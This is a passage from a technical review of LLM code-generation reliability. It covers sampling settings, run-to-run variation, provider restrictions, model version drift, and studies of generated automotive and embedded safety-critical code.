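| GPT-4o, default | 13 | 26 | 19 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, zero | 26 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, default | 17 | 15 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, zero | 27 | 1 | 29 | 3 |

At its default temperature, GPT-3.5 got something right on every template. At temperature zero, it answered 20 templates perfectly but got nothing right on 12. The other three models answered many more templates perfectly at temperature zero and got nothing right on only a few more, so that setting suited them better.

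Setting the temperature to zero did not remove all randomness. On one template involving a circular list, whose end joins its beginning, GPT-4o at temperature zero answered every question correctly at least once in five tries. But when a blank in the template was filled with −15, some of the five programs were correct and others handled the circular list wrongly.

The fourth column of the table shows that for 19 to 31 of the 60 templates, these models could solve the problem with some numbers but failed all five times with others. An engineer who adapts a prompt therefore needs to test the new program separately, because a model that wrote a correct program for a pump that stops at 90% may still get the program for 85% wrong.

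### What pass@k rewards

Many studies of code generation report one headline score, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all tests. To estimate it for a problem, a researcher generates n programs, counts the number c that pass, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the n all fail. The chance that all k pass comes from the same kind of counting:

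$$\text{all-pass} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose a model writes ten pump programs and seven pass, so a program picked at random has a 70% chance of passing. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten. Only one of them picks all three failures, so pass@3, the chance that at least one of the three programs passes, is 119/120, or about 99%. All three programs pass in 35 of the 120, or about 29%.

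Pass@k also favours settings that produce varied programs. For example, a model could be tested on ten problems under two settings. In the first, it writes the same program every time it is given a particular problem, and it gets seven of the ten problems right. In the second, each program has a 70% chance of passing on every problem, independently of the others.

| | Steady setting | Varied setting |
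|---|---|---|
| One program passes | 70% | 70% |
| At least one of five passes (pass@5) | 70% | 99.8% |
| All five pass | 70% | 17% |

The varied setting scores higher on pass@5 because only one of the five programs has to be correct. An engineer who generates a single program needs that one to be correct, and if they generate it again later, the new one must be correct too.

A high pass@k is useful when software can pick out the good program. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates C programs into Rust. The system compiles each translation and compares its behaviour with that of the C original on many automatically generated inputs. Such a check makes extra attempts worthwhile, but a program for a new pump has no original to compare with, so the engineer must supply some other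 check before varied attempts become useful.

Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, start from the same concern, that engineers run a coding agent once and need it to work. They propose a score called reliability@k, but it uses the pass@k formula, so it measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In their test with real models, they made eight attempts at each problem and set k to five. If four of the eight attempts fail, any set of five must include a success, so the score is a perfect 1.000.

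### Faults that temperature zero repeats

In *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs*, Donato, Mariani and colleagues (2025) looked for problems that a model can solve at one temperature but not at another. They collected 548 Java methods that developers had added to public projects after GPT-4o's training data ended, so that the model could not have memorised them. They asked GPT-4o to write each method from its signature, its description and the surrounding code. They requested each method ten times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0), with top-p at 0.95, and ran the original developers' tests on the results.

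The share of programs that compiled and passed rose only slightly, from 36.4% at temperature zero to 37.7% at 2.0. At temperatures of 1.2 and 2.0, the model solved more methods at least once in ten tries, including nearly all of those it solved at lower temperatures, but it solved the easier methods less consistently.

At temperature zero, the model failed in all ten attempts to write one simple method, which checks whether the rows of a table differ in length. It repeated a few mistakes, such as leaving out a bracket or defining a variable as `columnCount` and then calling it `column`. At temperatures 1.2 and 2.0, it wrote a version that passed. The tank rule fails in the same way when greedy decoding selects `>`.

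Donato and colleagues conclude that people who generate code should avoid temperature zero, while Honarvar and colleagues recommend it where reliability and reproducibility are critical. Their goals differ. Variety helps a user who can test several programs and keep one that works, but someone who will accept whatever comes back benefits from consistency. An engineer can get both by generating programs at a higher temperature and saving one that passes testing.

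### The unexplained result for top-p

The same study reports that top-p has a much stronger effect than temperature. The results below are from five tries per method, with temperature fixed at 1.2.

| Top-p | Did not compile | Compiled and passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 49.7% | 37.6% |
| 0.5 | 42.6% | 40.0% |
| 0 | 36.3% | 49.3% |

The bottom row is hard to explain. A top-p of zero should leave only the most likely token at any temperature, so the decoder should behave almost exactly as it does at temperature zero. But top-p zero gave 49.3%, while temperature zero gave 36.4%.

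Greedy decoding should gain little from repeated attempts. This held at temperature zero, but at top-p zero repeated attempts helped a great deal. For example, a method that checks whether a matrix is symmetric failed at first and passed by the fifth attempt. In total, 217 methods passed at least once at top-p zero but never at the two higher top-p values.

Donato and colleagues do not explain the difference. The provider's software may treat a top-p of zero as a special value, since the paper mentions that some implementations do not accept it, or the model or server may have changed between the two sets of requests. In either case, the experiment would have measured something other than the effect of the cut-off, so it is weak evidence that lowering top-p improves code. The resulting recommendation (temperature 1.2, top-p zero and at least five tries) needs to be tested again with both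 "greedy" settings run side by side.

Arora, Sayeed and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Large Language Model Hyperparameters for Code Generation*, also recommend low values, with a temperature below 0.5 and a top-p below 0.75. They tried 1,134 combinations of settings with GPT-3.5, varying two penalties on repeated words along with either temperature or top-p. With each combination, the model wrote one program for each of 13 Python tasks, for a total of 14,742 programs.

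The tasks were easy, such as writing a function that doubles a number, and 90.1% of the programs were correct. Correctness stayed fairly level up to a temperature of 1 and then declined, with much worse results above 1.5. A limit of 0.5 is therefore cautious, since results do not suddenly get worse at that point. The decline differs from the flat results for GPT-4o, perhaps because the models differ or because Donato and colleagues used a top-p of 0.95.

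The recommended ranges concern only correctness. Arora and colleagues generated one program per task at each combination of settings, so they could not tell whether the same settings would produce the same program twice.

### How papers treat temperature zero

Ouyang and colleagues surveyed 76 papers on code generation from January 2022 to July 2023 and found that only 21.1% accounted for variation between runs. Some later papers still describe temperature zero as free of variation. Weiss and colleagues write that it "means no variability", and Jiang and colleagues, in August 2026, call its output deterministic. Both descriptions fit greedy decoding with fixed arithmetic, but they may not hold for a hosted model. The inaccuracy does little harm in those two papers because both groups ran repeated attempts, but it could lead a reader to run a test only once.

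Errors can also enter when one paper cites another. Er and colleagues report that the founding study found identical code on 24.24% of CodeContests problems. In that study, the five programs agreed on no test output for 75.76% of problems. The remaining 24.24% are problems on which they agreed on at least one output, which programs can do even when their text is quite different.

Better practice is spreading. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (2026) ran 460 tasks in five languages on three models, ten times each at temperature zero, and kept all 69,000 programs for analysis. It fixed the seed for two models and relied on the repeats alone for the third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a study of C++ code, used three separate programs per model and task to see whether a model repeats its security mistakes or had just produced one unlucky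 sample.

### Old models, short problems and unknown servers

Most of the figures above, including many from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, come from models that their makers have since replaced. Settings may rank differently for newer models, as they did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Absolute pass rates from 2023 or 2024 are almost useless for judging what a current model can do.

The tasks also differ from control software because nearly all are self-contained functions that take an input, return an output and stop. A pump controller runs for months, stores earlier readings and has to act in time. Two versions could give the same output for every isolated reading and still respond differently when a sensor flickers around 90%. None of these test suites was designed to detect this.

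Few of the studies report the server's load, its hardware or the spacing of the requests, so it's usually impossible to tell whether two programs differ because of how the server batched the requests, a software update or an unannounced change of model. Atil and colleagues acknowledge that for hosted models they could only speculate about the cause. Requests sent within a few minutes of each other may also understate the variation that an engineer would see over several months. Three, five or ten repeats will usually miss a variant that turns up once in a hundred runs.

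Few experiments have repeated a request on models from 2026. Jacopin's experiments with Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero each produced six to eleven different program texts, and every program was correct. He concludes that evaluations need several runs even at temperature zero. The correctness is encouraging, but the task was to implement a well-known data structure with a clear specification.

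In their live test, Jiang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten programming problems, eight times each, under two different agent names. The system prompts differed only in the name. The model scored 0.988 on reliability@5 under one name and 0.793 under the other. If the score is a plain average over the ten problems, 0.793 is possible only when six of the ten had three or fewer passing programs out of eight. The model would then have failed most of its attempts on most of the problems, despite a score that looks like 79% reliability.

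## Differences between models, versions and the settings providers allow

Most of the experiments described so far included runs at temperature zero. Engineers can no longer choose that setting on the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. Engineers also have limited control over which model answers a request, because a provider can withdraw a model or reassign its name to a different one.

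### What the newest models accept

A customer's software sends a prompt and some settings to a hosted model through an API, which returns text. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should leave out temperature, top-p and top-k (a cut-off that keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens), and some values make the request fail. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists temperature and top-p as unsupported. Google Cloud tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to remove all three settings.

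| Model | Temperature and top-p | Lowest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Leave out; some values cause an error | Low; reasoning is always on |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Unsupported | Low |
| Gemini 4 | Remove from requests | Low |
| Open-weight model on the engineer's own server | The engineer chooses | Depends on the model |

The advice to set temperature to 0 is therefore obsolete for the three hosted families. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to Claude. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* requires temperature to be 1 or absent, and top-p to be at least 0.99 and below 1, or absent, so a request with temperature 0 and top-p 1 breaks both rules. For the next version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* allows only 0.99 for top-p, and a request can't include both temperature and top-p.

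GPT-6.2 also no longer returns log probabilities, which show how likely each token was. An engineer using an older model could have seen from them that `>` and `>=` were almost equally likely in the pump program, and then reworded the prompt. The only way to discover this with GPT-6.2 is to generate the program many times and compare the results.

Open-weight models remain fully adjustable because anyone can download the weights and run them. The Llama and Qwen models in the batch experiments are open-weight, as is Google's Gemma family. An engineer running these models with vLLM or SGLang can still choose greedy decoding, fix a seed and control the batch. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others may set its own limits on these settings.

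### Settings that fail and settings that do nothing

Restrictions on sampling settings spread over several generations of models. Users recorded in a table on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, that reasoning models generally accepted no sampling settings. GPT-5.2, however, accepted temperature and top-p at its default reasoning setting, "none".

OpenAI then changed the default reasoning effort. A developer complained in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that GPT-5.4 accepted a temperature when the request did not mention reasoning, while GPT-5.5 rejected the same request. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, this is because GPT-5.5 reasons at medium effort by default. GPT-6.2 has no "none" setting for reasoning effort. OpenAI says the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra has one, so that model may be worth trying for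 an engineer who wants to control the temperature and stay with OpenAI.

Anthropic removed the choice of sampling settings in a single step, between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In April 2026, a developer reported in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* that the new version rejected every temperature, top-p or top-k value except the default. The developer asked what people who had relied on temperature zero should do instead.

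Some services accept the setting but ignore it, so no error alerts the engineer. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says this happens when a request reaches that model through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. Google deprecated the three settings in July 2026, and a post on the software developer Vincent Schmalbach's blog reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.6 Flash ignore them. An engineer's log could then show "temperature 0" for a program that the model sampled at a different temperature.

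Google's documentation is inconsistent. A Google Cloud guide advises removing the settings for every Gemini 3 model but also suggests experimenting with them to improve results. A sample request for Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets temperature to zero. For Gemini 4 Argon, the reseller EvoLink says that values outside the valid range cause an error, but it does not say what happens to values inside the range, such as zero.

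An engineer can test whether the temperature setting works by setting it to zero and asking 20 times for something with many equally good answers, such as an invented name for a pump. Nearly all the names should match under greedy decoding. If they vary as much as they do without the setting, the setting probably has no effect.

To make output more deterministic, Google Cloud recommends a system instruction (a standing instruction sent with every request) that gives explicit rules. For the tank, a rule could be "stop the pump at 90% or above, and compare with `>=`". This should make the right operator far more likely, but it does not guarantee identical code, and it helps only with details the engineer specifies.

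### What a seed fixes

When a provider fixes the temperature at a value such as 1, the decoder picks each token at random, weighted by the model's scores. Reusing a seed repeats the random numbers, but the scores can still change with the other requests in the batch.

Sampling with a seed is more sensitive to those changes than greedy decoding. Suppose `>`, `>=` and `==` score 10, 9 and 8. The gaps between the scores match those in the first softmax example, so the probabilities at temperature 1 are also 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. One simple decoder draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks `>` if the number is below 0.665, `>=` if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and `==` otherwise. If the seed produces 0.660 at this step, the decoder picks `>`.

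Now suppose that a different batch raises the score of `>=` by one bfloat16 step, to 9.0625. The probability of `>` becomes

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + e^{9.0625} + e^{8}} \approx 0.655$$

The draw is still 0.660, but it now falls in the range for `>=`, so the program changes. Greedy decoding would have picked `>` both times, because `>` led by almost a full point. With the seed fixed, about one draw in a hundred would give a different token at this step despite that lead.

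In November 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed setting and promised to make its best effort to repeat outputs. Each response also carried a system fingerprint, a short code for the configuration that had produced it. If two runs with the same seed gave different programs and the fingerprints differed, the customer knew that OpenAI's configuration had changed. The fingerprint did not show what had changed, and the customer could not ask for the old configuration back. Matching fingerprints did not guarantee matching text, because they did not cover the other requests processed in the same batch, which could also affect the output.

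### Hidden reasoning

The newest models write reasoning before the program, often at much greater length than the code itself, which gives two runs many more points at which they can diverge. Because the model bases the program on that reasoning, a difference in the reasoning can change the code.

Given the prompt "turn the pump off when the tank reaches 90%", a model might write two different programs that both meet the request. In one run, its reasoning might lead to a program that only compares the level with 90%. In another, its reasoning might include the risk that the pump will switch on and off rapidly around 90%, and the program would then keep the pump off until the level fell to 85%.

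The customer often can't find out where the runs diverged. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model returns its reasoning as blocks with no text by default. The amount of reasoning can also vary between runs, because Anthropic's current models set it for each request. Anthropic saw Claude Fable 5.2 start subagents (further runs of a model) to review its own work at higher effort levels in a coding product, which adds more generated text.

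Customers can usually set an effort level, which controls how much a model reasons but is not a substitute for temperature. Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.2 default to high and Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, so a request that leaves the level out runs at a lower level on Opus 5.5 than on the other two. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 tends to reason more per turn than Opus 5 at the same effort level.

### What a version name guarantees

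A dated model name is meant to identify one set of weights. For example, OpenAI lists `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` as separate versions of GPT-4o. The undated `gpt-4o` is an alias, a name that the provider can point at different versions. The alias `chat-latest` is meant to change over time, and OpenAI released or updated the model behind it four times between 5 May and 6 August 2026.

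Some new models have no dated name to choose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the default snapshot as `gpt-6-astra`. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, included a date in the name of an update to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, calling it DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe the update as better at reasoning and coding than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An engineer who recorded only "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" could not tell which of the two wrote a program.

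Even when a model name fixes the weights, the provider can change the software that runs them. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex were running about 40% faster after changes to its serving software, with the weights unchanged. Speeding up a server often involves new kernels or different batching, both of which can alter rounding, so where two tokens had almost equal probability, the model could have started choosing the other one. OpenAI did not say whether any outputs changed. In March it fixed a small fault in how GPT-5.4 processed images and told customers they didn't need to do anything. An engineer who had generated code from a photographed wiring diagram might have got a different program from the same photograph after the fix.

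From GPT-6.2 onward, one of OpenAI's interfaces places a request's top-level instructions after the rest of the input. The same request can therefore reach older and newer models with its text in a different order.

### How retirement ends access

When a provider retires a model, it may shut the model down, so requests fail and the engineer notices. Google did this to `gemini-2.0-flash-001`, a numbered version, on 1 June 2026. The provider may instead keep the name working and send its requests to another model. This is less disruptive but worse for repeatability, because the engineer may not notice the change.

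Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. From 8 October, the Gemini API automatically sent requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An engineer who requested Gemini 3.7 Flash through the API to generate a pump program in September, and again in November, would have used two different models without changing any settings. In mid-November, Google Cloud still listed `gemini-3.7-flash` among the models available on its separate business platform, so the same name may have meant different models on two Google services.

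Gemini 4 Argon had a similarly short life on the Gemini API. Google made it generally available there on 13 October 2026. It will start automatically routing requests away from the model on 15 December, according to its announcement in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Other models last longer. AWS, for example, promises to keep Claude Fable 5.1 available until at least 1 September 2027. That is a long time for a hosted model, but a pump controller may run for decades.

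Once a provider retires a model, an outside engineer can't use it to regenerate a program at any temperature. A downloaded open-weight model remains usable as long as someone keeps the files and a machine that can run them.

### Drift between versions

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave 50 easy programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They submitted the answers, exactly as the models wrote them, to the website that hosts the problems. The site accepted 52% of the March answers and 10% of the June answers.

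Most of the drop came from formatting. The June version put marks around its code that display it neatly in a chat window but make the submission invalid. With the marks removed, the site accepted 70% of the June answers, so the newer version wrote better code, but its formatting broke any software that relied on the old format. Both models are no longer available, but any upgrade can cause the same problem.

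*SOEN-101* (Lin, Kim and Chen, 2024) tried to make results depend less on the model version by dividing programming tasks among several GPT-3.5 agents with roles such as developer and tester. The share of correct programs stayed stable across versions of GPT-3.5. How a team organises the work can therefore matter as well as which version it uses.

### Telling models apart by their code

*Token Signatures of Code* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) allows a large-scale comparison of the effects of model, temperature and prompt. It tested ten models: eight from OpenAI, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, plus xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

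Using identical prompts and a temperature of 1, each model wrote 1,000 Python programs for each of 22 machine-learning tasks, then repeated the whole set. The models wrote 440,000 programs in total.

The researchers counted how often each program used the 500 most common words in the code being compared. They then trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about those counts, to identify which of two sets a program came from. They used 80% of the programs for training and the rest for testing, where an accuracy of 50% is no better than chance.

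| Sets compared | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same model, two runs at temperature 1 | About 50% |
| Different models | Very high, often close to 100% |
| Grok 4 at different temperatures | About 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 at different temperatures | Below 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without an instruction to print less | 100% |

GPT-5.2 used `exist_ok`, an option that stops Python from failing when a folder already exists, in 21,922 of 22,000 programs, while GPT-4o used it in 20 of 22,000. Checking for that word would correctly identify which of the two models wrote a program 99.8% of the time.

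The models also differed in more than one word. The researchers removed the most useful word, retrained the tree and repeated this until few words were left. The score they published for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 works out to an average accuracy of about 88% over the whole process. Closely related models were harder to tell apart by their comments alone, but could still be identified by their code.

Wang and colleagues compared 352,000 programs written by Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. Claude's programs differed most between 0.3 and 1, but even then the tree identified the temperature correctly less than 65% of the time. Changing the prompt had a far larger effect. The added instruction concerned only printed messages, but programs written with and without it could still be told apart after the researchers removed the word `print`, so the instruction had also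 changed the code in other ways.

These results describe large collections of programs, and two indistinguishable collections may not share a single program. The study did not test temperature zero or measure correctness. Its word counts leave out symbols, so two pump programs that differ only in `>` and `>=` would look identical. The results are good evidence that changing the model or prompt alters the style of code more than moderately changing the temperature. They don't show which change is more likely to introduce a fault, or whether models that write differently also make different mistakes, which matters to anyone who uses several models for redundancy.

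### The record of a generation

To trace how a program was generated, a team needs to record the model's weights and version, the prompt, the settings, and the serving software and hardware. The table shows how much of this information is available.

| Item | On the team's own server | With a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The files and a checksum | Hidden |
| Version | The exact release | The name requested, which may be an alias or lead to another model |
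| Prompt | Everything the model receives | The text sent, but not necessarily its final order or any text the provider adds |
| Settings | Every value, including the seed | The values sent, but not always the values used |
| Serving software | Version, options and number format | Hidden |
| Hardware | Type and number of GPUs | Hidden |

A team that runs a model on its own server should record file checksums, the batch size and whether the server reused stored results. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A team that uses a hosted model can record the date and time, the effort level, the model name in the response and any fingerprint or request number.

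The model name in the response matters most when a service can switch models partway through. If a customer has turned on fallback for Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's safety filters decline a request, Anthropic can pass that request to Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. A log that records only the model the customer requested would then show the wrong model for the program.

A customer can also watch for changes that the provider does not announce, for example by sending the same prompts every month and comparing the programs with those from earlier months, using both tests and word counts like those of Wang and colleagues. A sudden shift in style would suggest a new model or a change to the text the model receives. This method would probably miss a change in rounding that affects one program in a hundred, so the team still has to keep the exact file it tested.

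## Tests of generated vehicle functions and embedded code

Most of the repetition experiments used short, self-contained exercises, but researchers at Volvo Cars, Scania and several universities have asked models for code closer to control software, such as functions that brake, change lanes or warn a driver. The best model wrote the simplest functions correctly almost every time and seldom wrote the hardest ones correctly. For functions of intermediate difficulty, the same request produced a working program on some runs and a faulty one on others. Few of the studies report the sampling temperature, so it is hard to tell how much of this variation an engineer could have removed by lowering it.

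### Four driving functions, 20 attempts each

In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and five open-weight models on four functions for a simulated car. The team came from Volvo Cars and two universities in Gothenburg. Each model generated each function 20 times, for a total of 480 programs. The prompt briefly described the function and explained how to read the car's state and send it commands, but included no partly written code.

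The researchers designed seven traffic scenarios around the two harder functions, adaptive cruise control and an evasive lane change. In three of them, another vehicle cuts in 0.4 seconds ahead of the car and immediately slows down. The car travels at 120, 80 or 40 km/h, and at the highest speed the gap is about 13 metres. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping allows a skilled driver 0.75 seconds to react, so a person could hardly respond in time.

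Two more scenarios, used only for the evasive lane change, put a third vehicle in the lane the car would move into, either standing still or driving alongside the car. The last two scenarios contain no danger, so the program should not intervene. The prompts did not mention any of the scenarios, so the models could not tailor their code to them.

In the study, a program succeeded only if it passed every test for its function, worked without manual changes, controlled only its assigned signal and kept the car on the road. For the two harder functions, it also had to avoid collisions.

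| Function | GPT-4 successes in 20 | Other models' successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Brake when speed exceeds 10 m/s | 20 | From 4 (CodeLlama) to 17 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Change lane to the right if another vehicle is in the car's lane | 18 | "2 cases" for DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral; none for the rest |
| Adapt speed to the vehicle in front (cruise control) | 6 | Mistral 3, CodeGemma 1; none for the rest |
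| Change lane to avoid an imminent collision | 1 | None |

It is unclear from the paper whether DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral had two successes each or two between them. The paper concludes that between 15% and 100% of programs failed, even though none of GPT-4's braking programs did. Even that result rules out only failure rates above about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

A function's difficulty depended on more than its number of steps. Nouri and colleagues point out that a lane change needs an exact command, 1 for left or −1 for right, and that a single extra command can send the car off the road. A braking or cruise control program can still work if a value is slightly wrong. This may explain why Mistral did no worse on cruise control than on the apparently simpler lane change.

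The paper identifies the exact version of every model but gives neither the temperature nor top-p. It also counts successes without comparing the programs, so GPT-4's 20 braking programs could all have had different code. The results show how often a request led to a working program under one unknown setting.

### How the programs failed

The researchers also catalogued the faults to help people who review generated code. Some programs solved a different problem from the one in the prompt. When prompted for code to brake the car, Mistral twice wrote code that reversed the car's speed, and the two DeepSeek models wrote three programs that lowered the speed without using the brakes.

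Some lane-change programs spread a single change over two steps. The simulator treated each step as a separate command, so the car crossed two lanes and could leave the road. A test that calls the function only once would miss this fault.

Most models also wrote code that crashes when the vehicle and the one in front travel at the same speed. The code calculates time to collision by dividing the gap between them by the speed at which the gap is closing, which in this case is zero. A cruise control system that works well will spend much of its time in this situation, because its purpose is to match the speed of the vehicle in front, though Nouri and colleagues call it an edge case.

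CodeGemma's code often treated the first car in the simulator's list as the one ahead, without checking its position. Other programs used the wrong name for a value even though the prompt gave the right one. CodeLlama and Mistral sometimes returned an explanation or an outline instead of code.

GPT-4's failures were harder to spot. Of its 40 programs for the two harder functions, three failed to run, 30 ran but failed at least one test, and seven passed every test. Some of the 30 changed lanes too late because GPT-4 had set a poor threshold for the safe distance or the time to collision. An engineer would normally take these values from a standard or from company data, but the prompt deliberately left them out, which partly explains why only one program in 20 succeeded.

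### Feedback from the simulator

A second Volvo study tested whether a model could fix its own failed programs. In *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025) turned the simulator's logs into a short report in plain English, with details such as the time and speed of a collision. They gave the model the report and the failed program and asked for a new version.

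For cruise control, GPT-4 succeeded on 6 of 20 first attempts and then on 5 of 14 corrections. For the evasive lane change, it succeeded on one first attempt and one correction. The open-weight models did not improve with correction, possibly because the longer correction prompt was too long for them to handle. The first-round successes match those in the earlier paper, so the two studies probably share those runs and should not count as separate evidence.

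Nouri and colleagues conclude that repairing a failed program is better than discarding it, but their results give little support for this. For cruise control, corrections succeeded 36% of the time and fresh attempts 30%, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few programs. For the evasive lane change, six corrections made the program worse. The reported average increase of 9.2% in the number of passed tests after correction appears to exclude those six.

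The correction prompt also included descriptions of the traffic scenarios, which the first prompt left out. A corrected program may therefore work in those seven scenarios but fail in others.

Eleven experts from two car makers watched a recorded demonstration. Seven called the tool very useful and four useful, but they wanted people to keep reviewing any code meant for production. The first Volvo paper suggests occasionally giving reviewers programs that have already failed, to see whether they notice.

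In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) allowed many more corrections. They had a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, write cruise control in C++ and revise it until it passed a series of checks. Three independent runs took an average of 16.3 rounds, eight of them on unit tests, which check the function's outputs for chosen inputs. All three final programs kept about ten metres behind a simulated vehicle and stayed within the limit on acceleration.

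To discourage the model from tailoring its code to particular tests, Kirchner and Knoll withheld the details of failed unit tests and varied the behaviour of the vehicle in front. Their results suggest that a small model can produce a working program if it has enough attempts and a good check. But a ten-metre gap is reasonable only in slow traffic. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers that distance in 0.36 seconds, so the result should not be extended to motorway speeds.

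### Specifications for a reactor and for trucks

Two studies from 2024 tested how the wording of requirements affected the code. In *An Empirical Study of the Code Generation of Safety-Critical Software Using LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked for code to shut down a nuclear reactor and to run a car's cruise control. They compared a general description, an itemised list of requirements, and a longer prompt that also explained specialised terms and set coding standards.

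| Prompt | Functions complete | Functions correct | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 30% | 60% | 63 |
| Itemised requirements | 80% | 80% | 116 |
| Longer prompt with terms and standards | 100% | 100% | 144 |

The shutdown program generated from the general description lacked the comparator that checks a reading against its limits. The version generated from itemised requirements had a comparator but no hysteresis (separate levels for switching on and off), which the pump program has because it stops at 90% and waits for 85% before restarting.

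The table gives one code length per prompt, so each percentage appears to describe a single program. The percentages illustrate well what a vague request leaves out, but they cannot show how reliably the longer prompt works.

*Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (Patil, Ung and Nyberg, 2024) reports a study at the truck maker Scania in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote C code for three truck modules. The modules warn of a low oil level, control the brake lights and activate backup power steering. The researchers then used the verification tool Frama-C to try to prove that each program met a formal specification, which is a stricter check than testing it in a set of scenarios.

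Each module's requirements came in seven versions, written in general English, detailed English, formal notation or a combination of these, and each model wrote one program per version. All 21 of GPT-4 Turbo's programs compiled, and Frama-C fully proved seven of them. For GPT-3.5, 14 compiled and five were fully proved. The paper's conclusion reports full proofs for two of the three modules, but its tables show at least one for each. No program written from general English alone was fully proved.

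Five of the fully proved programs were GPT-4 Turbo's versions of the power steering module. They fell into three groups, and a comparison tool could not match programs from different groups. Patil and colleagues take this as a sign that the specification allowed several interpretations, though the tool can also miss a match when two programs behave alike but have very different structures. A proof covers only the behavior in the specification, so two proved programs may still handle an unmentioned case differently. An engineer who regenerates a proved program could get a different program that also passes the proof.

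The Scania study is unusual in reporting its settings, a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 1. The researchers chose 0.8 to get more varied programs. Because they generated only one program for each version of the requirements, they could not tell whether a second attempt would have passed too.

Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026) followed up the Scania work in *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*. They noted that a function can satisfy its formal specification and still call another function it shouldn't or read a variable before the program has set it, so they added rules on how modules may interact and built a tool to check most of them.

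The steering fluid module has 88 lines of C, and its specifications take up 271 lines. An engineer needed about two weeks to specify and verify each of the two modules studied. In preliminary trials, two language models produced code that passed every check. Code written by Scania's engineers passed the proofs but broke several coding rules.

### Coding rules and working code

Those coding rules come from MISRA C, which, like MISRA C++, restricts programmers to constructs that are less likely to cause errors in critical systems. Software can check many of the rules, so they are convenient for comparing models. But a program can follow every rule and still do the wrong thing. The faulty tank program would pass, because no MISRA rule forbids using `>` where the plant needs `>=`.

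In *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Öztop (2026) told six AI tools to write fully compliant C for two tasks. The tasks were computing a checksum and byte stuffing, which rewrites a message to contain no zeros so that a zero can mark its end. Each tool tried each task three times.

| Tool | Checksum: average violations | Byte stuffing: average violations | Byte stuffing: worked first time |
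|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2 of 3 |
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

On the byte-stuffing task, Claude's programs broke the fewest rules, but Claude also had the highest number of faulty programs. Two of its three programs put extra zeros in the output, which could cause a receiver to stop reading the message too early. ChatGPT's programs broke about five times as many rules, but they all worked.

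Öztop suggests that Claude may put the rules ahead of the logic. The checksum results do not fit that explanation, since Claude broke the most rules on that task and all its programs worked. With three attempts per task, the byte-stuffing result may be partly luck, but it shows that a program with few violations can still fail.

The counts also depend on things that have little to do with safety. Just over half of the byte-stuffing violations (68 of 132) were of one advisory rule, that a function should have a single exit point. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot also wrote an unrequested decoder, and the extra code created more chances to break a rule.

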